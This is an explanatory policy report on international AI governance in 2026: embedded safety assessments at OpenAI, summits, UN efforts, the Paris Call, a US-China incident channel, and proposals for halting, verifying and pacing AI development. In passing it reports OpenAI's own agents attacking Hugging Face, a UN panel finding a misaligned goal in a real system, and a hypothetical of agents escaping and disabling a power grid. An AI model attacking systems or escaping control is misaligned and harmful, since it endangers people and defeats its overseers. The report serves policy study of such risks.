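On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, cover narrower projects:

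- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its team as six people.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
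- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangements do not fulfill Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Several safety researchers made the same criticism to NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

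The projects are also shorter than outside experts recommend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls for continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. A six-week visit can show whether OpenAI's tests are sound at the time, but not whether staff will still follow the rules under pressure months later.

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information before they publish. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks, but makes it harder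 to report a problem that only OpenAI's staff have seen.

Transluce takes no payment and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can examine at least one of them. The main model behind the July attack was for internal use, so under these terms Transluce could have found a serious fault in it and been unable to tell the public. It would have had to report the fault to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

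## Whether states can act together

When Transluce finds a fault in one of OpenAI's private models, it can tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Governments in other countries have no comparable source of information, although the same fault could harm their citizens. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a failure at one company could spread across borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

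A country can regulate the companies on its own territory, but it then bears all the losses from slowing down while other countries share the benefit. Suppose ten countries are developing AI. Each country that slows down loses 10 units but reduces the expected damage in all ten countries by 3 units each. If all ten slow down, each has a net gain of 20 (30 − 10). A country that slows down alone has a net loss of 7 (3 − 10) and may also fall behind its rivals. Each has a reason to wait for the others, even though all would be better off acting together.

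An international agreement can solve this problem if countries keep it. That depends on whom it binds, what they have to do, who checks, and what happens to anyone who breaks it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, does well on all four points. Every UN member has joined. Rich countries first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, then tightened the limits to require an almost complete stop by 1996. Poorer countries got more time, and later money from a fund that rich countries pay into. Governments report their production and trade every year, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the gases in the air. When a country breaks the rules, the other members usually start by offering help, but they can also suspend its rights under the treaty. Members restrict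 trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

These checks exposed a serious breach. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again.

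Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They could do so because they began with a modest limit and planned to review it. Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without every parliament having to ratify the change. An AI agreement would need a similar way to update its limits, since any technical threshold in it would soon be out of date.

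The comparison fails mainly because the incentives differ. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would bring the country far more than it cost, even if no other country took part. In the ten-country example, this would mean reducing the damage at home by more than 10, so a country gains by going first. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, and militaries did not expect better refrigerants to give them an advantage in war.

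Compliance is also harder to check for AI. A CFC is a known molecule that stays in the air for decades, whereas satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what it is training. The ozone layer could withstand the six years between the rise in CFC-11 and the report that revealed it, but AI changes faster, and six years ago the most capable language model was GPT-3.

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

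Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration imposed no specific obligations, but the summit helped governments learn more about AI. It led to the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes around the same time.

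Companies made the most specific promises, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Mistral signed but still had no full safety framework in mid-2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, and all four have since weakened or dropped promises to pause. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the commitments, and the only penalty was a low grade from the Future of Life Institute.

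Later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. By the New Delhi summit a year later, governments were asking less of each other and agreement was broader. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

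### The United Nations

The UN includes almost every country but can rarely compel a country to act. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. According to its founding description, quoted in Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the dialogue exists for governments and others to "deliberate". It produced a summary of the discussions but set no obligations.

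The UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is more useful for now. Its 40 experts published their first brief in September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system for the first time. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Governments without their own experts can work from this brief. But the panel cannot order a company to hand over evidence, so it depends heavily on what companies and their chosen investigators disclose.

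Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Its members therefore have good reason to disclose their interests fully, though the brief was critical of OpenAI.

Political interest has grown quickly. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). That week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face called at the Security Council for common standards for testing models.

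#### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be accountable too (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Countries would still have to decide who appoints the overseers and what happens when someone ignores them.

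A year is ambitious, but countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, after several years of talks on a looser convention. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to keep to the timetable. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a framework agreed by November of that year would still take time to put into practice.

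### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried working with a smaller group. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, on 9 November, as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain soon joined, and two weeks later Macron said 18 heads of state and government had signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on the original list, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

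The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is more specific than most summit declarations. Developers promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which would cover tests like the one that went wrong at OpenAI in July. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agrees to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

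The declaration's checks are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little where a government has made its standards voluntary, as the United States did with the White House accord. The version that the Dutch government published lists "verification" among urgent priorities, and the earlier Canadian version omits the word, but neither version creates a body to do the verifying. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement.

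Macron has since argued that agreeing to the declaration's principles should be a condition of access to markets. This would work much like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. The European Union already has the power to restrict sales of models that break its own rules. Such a condition could put real pressure on Google and Meta, which earn a great deal in Europe. The threat of losing access would be less credible if European businesses depended on the models.

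Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

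The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or weaken it until it required very little. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards for discussion, which will show more clearly than the four aims what Britain wants countries to accept.

| | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
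|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Every UN member | Keep production and use within set limits | Governments report; scientists measure the air | Help first, then possible loss of treaty rights |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Nobody legally | Mostly follow broad principles; some companies promised safety frameworks | Journalists and nonprofits | Criticism |
| UN panel and Geneva dialogue | Nobody | Study and discuss AI | Does not apply | Does not apply |
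| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Adopt common safety measures and tests | Independent overseers, not yet chosen | Undecided |
| Paris Call | Its signatories, politically | Build shutdown mechanisms, share warnings | National authorities and outside evaluators, in part | No set penalty |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Keep AI under human control, report incidents | Independent experts, not yet chosen | Undecided |
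| US and Chinese incident channel | Both governments, politically | Keep a line open | Nobody | No set penalty |

### The United States and China

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

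The channel could still be valuable. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American company and disabled part of China's power grid. Officials in Beijing might think the American government had attacked them, and a prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating, but only if they believed it. For this reason, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis.

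But Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs in late May, but the company did not discover until about 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, the hotline would have been no use until then. The hotline will work only if domestic rules make companies monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.

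#### Whether restraint is realistic

Many people doubt that the United States and China could agree to anything more demanding, such as a limit on the pace of AI development. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition, deep mistrust and American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to give up an advantage to avoid it.

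That makes an early agreement to slow down unlikely, but rivals can cooperate on narrower matters. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and later limited their nuclear arsenals while remaining enemies. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts told Lim and Kok that cybersecurity and crisis management were also promising areas for cooperation.

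People who expect more cooperation argue that both governments would lose if AI escaped control. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). He could say this without committing China to anything, and China did not join the first signatories in Paris. Still, if Xi believes it, he has a reason to want limits on American companies as well as on Chinese ones. Sharing a warning would require little concession from either side, but a limit on training would be a much bigger step, because each side would need to verify that the other was complying.

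#### What a lead in computing power changes

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, and people disagree about what that means for negotiations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

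The estimate is good evidence that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs at a single site. But it compares only two data centres, and China could spread its training across several sites. Chinese companies may also be able to rent chips abroad. Computing capacity is also an imperfect guide to how capable a country's models are. Chinese companies publish some of the best open models, and Kapoor and Narayanan put open models at most a few months behind the frontier.

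A 14-fold gap in compute may not give the United States much time either. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as the Centre for Future Generations estimated, then in about two and a half years a site the size of Horinger could do what Colossus 2 can do today. American companies would be past today's level by then if they kept racing, but if they stopped there to make AI safe, they would have about that long before a site like Horinger caught up. They would have less time if China built more capacity or somebody stole the model's weights.

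The US lead could make an agreement easier, because the United States can slow down a little without falling behind. It could also relax its export controls on the better chips China wants, in return for limits that it could verify, although China might later break the limits and keep the chips. But Bessent kept export controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

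The American lead over China in AI can also make an agreement harder. If both countries froze AI development today, China would be accepting second place, perhaps permanently. An American government confident of winning might also see no need to negotiate. China would more readily accept a deal that guaranteed it some of the benefits of AI or let it catch up to a common limit, but either concession would be hard to defend in Washington.

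### Countries with little capacity of their own

Most countries have no frontier AI company and cannot test the models their people use. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the United States and China hold most of the advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue (about two thirds of the delegations) had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

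Some governments have little influence over AI norms. They may lack a place in the negotiations, or the technical staff to make use of one, according to research cited in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026). A delegation without specialists can object to a proposed testing standard but will find it hard to write a better one. A government that gets what it wants in negotiations still needs officials and infrastructure to enforce the result at home.

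Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI expertise. Britain is offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute. Smaller countries could provide local testers in return. The UN panel reports that models work far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, so these testers could find dangerous failures that a laboratory in California would miss.

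Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants more control than that. She said at the summit that her government should buy a company's models only if it gets a "kill switch" to cut off access to them in an emergency. Such a switch would help if a model used by a hospital or ministry in Barbados began to malfunction. It would not stop an agent that somebody was running abroad, and a country that relied heavily on a model might not dare to cut it off.

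Small countries have more influence if they host a crucial industry. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, so an agreement to restrict advanced chips would need Dutch cooperation. Barbados has no such leverage and is too small a market to dictate terms to OpenAI or Google. But it could join other countries in demanding the same conditions, or accept only models that meet European rules.

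Mottley also agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. The Paris signatories recognised that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders, but did not settle it. A court in Barbados might order an American company to pay, but if the company had no property there, the bank would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the order.

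## Proposals to keep the transition reversible

An American court might make an AI company compensate a bank in Barbados, but it could not recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had copied. To keep such mistakes from becoming permanent, governments have to prepare in advance. The most ambitious proposals would let them halt AI development if they later decided to. Others would slow development now, or help society manage if it ever had to switch AI off.

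### Being able to halt AI development

Most plans for a halt focus on training rather than inference (running a trained model), because training is easier to detect. Suppose the world had ten million AI chips. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 of them, at most 100 such runs could happen at once. If running the finished model took eight, up to 1.25 million copies could run at once, each on a cluster small enough to hide in an office. Training also takes months, which gives inspectors time to find it, whereas someone could misuse a finished model in an afternoon.

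This difference between training and inference is shrinking because in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which is inference. An inspector who looked only for traditional training runs could miss this kind of training.

#### Preparing without halting

Barnett, who mapped how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes five recommendations for preserving that ability, none of which would stop any AI research today.

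- *Track chips.* Governments would find out who owns the existing chips and act against smuggling. New chips would have to prove their location in order to work. Small customers would mostly rent computing power over the internet, which would keep the chips themselves in a few large data centres.
- *Keep the supply of chips concentrated.* Countries would sell chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept inspections later.
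- *Develop monitoring.* Researchers would build devices that can tell training from inference, even when a government is trying to fool them.
- *Track capabilities.* Developers would report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips. Governments could also station inspectors at AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants.
- *Build diplomatic ties.* The United States and China would tell each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

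Barnett expects these measures to impose a relatively small burden now. That is plausible for reporting and diplomacy, but discouraging sales to small buyers would impose a larger one by making universities and start-ups depend on a few large cloud companies. Smuggled chips and chips at secret military sites could undermine the tracking, and there will probably be more of both the longer governments wait.

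*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could help halt such activities and rates how ready the technology is for each. Fifteen face no technical obstacle, including tracking shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and shutting down chip factories. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining eight, which include chips that report their own location and hardware that enforces rules on how it is used, have no working prototype. The ratings date from July 2025, so some may be out of date.

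Some proposals suggest that governments could already enforce a crude halt by finding the large data centres and cutting their power. Most of the technology still to be developed would make a halt more precise, so that hospitals and businesses could keep using safe models while inspectors blocked dangerous training. Research on monitoring would make a halt less disruptive, so it is useful even to people who doubt that one will ever be necessary.

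#### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for using these tools comes from MIRI, the institute where Barnett works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty. It would work as follows:

1. The United States and China form an executive council and bring in as many other countries as they can.
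2. Members locate existing AI chips. They move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
3. Members ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
4. Members restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.
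5. They respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and disrupt the project by other means if those fail.

People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the limit on new general-purpose models would be strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much training as the treaty would allow.

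The limit on unmonitored clusters leaves some room for cheating. If an H100 does about 500 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly half its rated speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. That margin is comfortable only if training methods don't improve. If they become three times as efficient every year, a run of 10^24 calculations four years from now will achieve as much as a run 81 times larger today. A single invention can also raise efficiency suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold.

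The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and inspectors could interview them. But a ban on research is much harder to police than a ban on large data centres, and interviews would be far less useful if AI systems did the research.

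Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo the benefits of better AI, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and impose losses on industry and investors, possibly for decades. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked. Those conditions make the halt more reversible than a permanent ban, but the draft leaves their details open, and governments could argue for years about whether they had been met.

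The draft treaty may also need more intrusive controls than it contains. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their plan concentrates on training, and that governments would have to control inference too once AI could substantially automate AI research. AI may already have reached that stage, depending on how much automation counts as substantial.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler option, halting production of new AI chips. Rivals could verify a halt without learning what anyone's existing chips were doing, because the factories are few, large and easy to observe. But a halt would leave existing chips in use, so it becomes less effective the longer governments wait. According to forecasts they cited in 2025, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

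### How rivals could check on each other

A government has little reason to accept limits if its rival can secretly ignore them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how countries could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

First, a country declares what its data centres have been doing. Inspectors then have to establish that the country produced its models in the way it described, that the models follow the agreed rules, that the declared activities account for all the computing in known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat will do so on whichever of these is hardest to check, so excellent monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if nobody looked for secret ones.

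Suppose China declares that a data centre spent three months training a particular model. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a few computers that both China and the United States trust, and check whether the results match. Power meters would show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. Carefully designed equipment could report whether China had kept the rules, without giving American inspectors a copy of the model.

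Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather such evidence:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary spying.

If each of the six methods had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, all six would expose it about 98 percent of the time. The last three would do so about 88 percent of the time, and they need little new technology. The real figures would probably be lower, because a government that intimidated its engineers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

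#### The nuclear precedent

Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that great powers can accept intrusive inspections by rivals, even of their most sensitive weapons. Under the first treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each side let the other's inspectors visit its nuclear missile and bomber bases.

The precedent is less encouraging about speed and durability. The negotiations began in 1982 and took nine years. Inspections under a later treaty, New START, stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Missiles are also easier to verify than AI because inspectors could simply count them, while verifying AI would require working out what was being computed.

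Inspections can deter rivals from cheating even though no system will catch every violation. A secret project that needs thousands of chips, a large power supply and hundreds of engineers who keep quiet runs a serious risk of discovery, and it becomes less attractive if the other side would stop holding back once it found out. Inspections would deter far less once a handful of people could do the same work on a few chips.

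#### Monitoring could concentrate power

The same tools could help a government control its own people. Officials who can track every AI chip could deny computing power to political opponents, and they could use interviews with researchers to intimidate them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their proposed treaty. They argue that without the treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it if it worked as intended.

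That comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would consider the harm from surveillance certain and the benefit speculative. Baker and colleagues' safeguards are useful in both cases. They would limit monitoring to very large clusters, protect confidential information, and require several parties to approve any remote shutdown of chips.

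The draft treaty breaks the first of these safeguards because it would extend monitoring to clusters of just over 16 chips. It would intrude on many more organisations, and Baker and colleagues' methods, which they designed for thousands of chips, might not work on such small clusters. This is another reason to act while dangerous training still requires a great many chips. Acting later would mean monitoring more and more ordinary computers as training comes to require fewer chips.

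### Speed limits

A speed limit keeps AI development going but gives people more time to notice problems and fix them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
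3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.
4. Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and let victims sue companies that followed the rules but failed to take reasonable care.

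Lifland supports the first three principles and the government's power to block models, but warns that officials will have to make contested judgements because nobody can yet measure the risks well. The government's order against Anthropic's Fable model in June shows how badly such a judgement can go without a settled process, so the procedures in any law would matter as much as the power to block models.

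#### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has started following a weaker version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, although he says it may be extended.

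The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

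Anthropic is delaying one training run from November to January while the rest of its research continues. The January run can therefore use better methods than a November run could have, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland's group estimates that delaying the run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The estimate is a good reason not to call the postponement a pause in AI progress, but it does not show that the six weeks were wasted. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. If those fixes prevent the theft of a dangerous model, they will matter far more than a three-day delay.

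#### What a waiting period would achieve

Lifland expects waiting periods to cause longer delays, because they would apply to every new generation of models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's latest model. The table also includes a different proposal, the project's cap on the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable.

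| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

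These estimates all come from one group's way of modelling AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The estimated delays are short because during each wait researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler calculation. If superintelligence is six generations away and all progress stops during each wait, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because progress would continue during the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate, objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer one unless competitors do the same, and argues that Anthropic should stop whether or not they do.

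Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A wait could be more valuable than its average effect suggests, because it would slow development most when people have the least time to react. If a company takes six months to produce each new generation, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most a third. If AI can produce its own successor in two weeks, the same wait could make the cycle about five times as long, provided the previous model could not do the research nearly as well.

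#### Making a speed limit enforceable

A company could evade the waiting period by releasing many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model. It could also run a new model on unmonitored computers to do forbidden research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should first report what they use their compute for, and that outside auditors should verify the reports. Without verified reports, a waiting period would depend largely on trusting the companies.

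The same reports would make it possible to limit compute directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. Under the proposed 15 percent cap, the company would move most of that compute to serving customers and to safety work. The extra sales would offset some of the cost. Auditors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which can be difficult when the same experiment serves both.

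The AI Futures Project's earlier proposals deal with this by requiring publication. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies use perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would be less likely to disguise valuable capabilities research as safety work if its competitors could read it. Another option is a much longer wait, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

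#### Storing up a sudden jump

Slowing one part of AI development while others continue can lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, and in that time the stock of chips grows tenfold and training methods become three times as efficient each year. When the ban ends, companies could immediately use 90 times as much effective compute as they could before it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, but complains that nobody has agreed on what it means in practice.

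One reply is to limit chips and research as well as training, as the strictest plans do. Another is to lift any limit gradually. Even ending a 15 percent cap all at once would more than quadruple the compute that the company in Larsen and Dean's example has for capabilities research. A waiting period has less of this problem, because training can continue while people test the latest model. But removing the danger entirely would also require restricting research, the hardest part of a halt to enforce.

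#### Slowing down beside a rival

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind, because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. American companies could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for customers, defence and safety. Parrack also notes that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might delay it less than it seems.

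This is a strong reply to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. The reply depends on export controls continuing to work and on companies protecting their models and methods from theft. Parrack thinks the leading companies are not on track to prevent such theft, and sees that as a further reason to slow down.

### If-then commitments and staged release

An if-then commitment is a promise to act, for example by tightening security or stopping training, once a model has a specified dangerous ability. It imposes almost no burden until then, and it keeps open the option of stopping later without requiring people to agree now on whether a stop will be necessary. Amodei's fifth principle would turn such promises into law.

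Four leading companies have weakened or dropped voluntary promises to pause. A law could remove the excuse that competitors have not paused, but it would not improve the tests for dangerous abilities. Barnett and colleagues judge that defining measurable thresholds still needs significant work. A sensible law would therefore also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. If the required response applied unless the developer could show that the model lacked the ability, weak tests would cause unnecessary delays rather than missed dangers.

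Limits on estimated risk can also seem stricter than they are. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring each company's work to carry less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. At 1 percent a month, a single company's risk would reach about 11 percent over a year. They consider a risk limit ideal in principle, but admit that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them.

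#### Testing before internal use

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first and to others only after tests. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations. A company can reverse each stage as long as it controls the weights, so it should publish them last, if at all.

The usual stages begin too late for models that companies use only internally. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a rule for that earlier period:

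1. During training, the developer regularly saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. The auditor can later identify that version without ever holding a copy.
2. For a fixed period, staff may use that version only for safety testing. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90.
3. If the tests go well, staff can start to use it for other work. Training of later versions continues throughout, so the rule does not store up a large jump.

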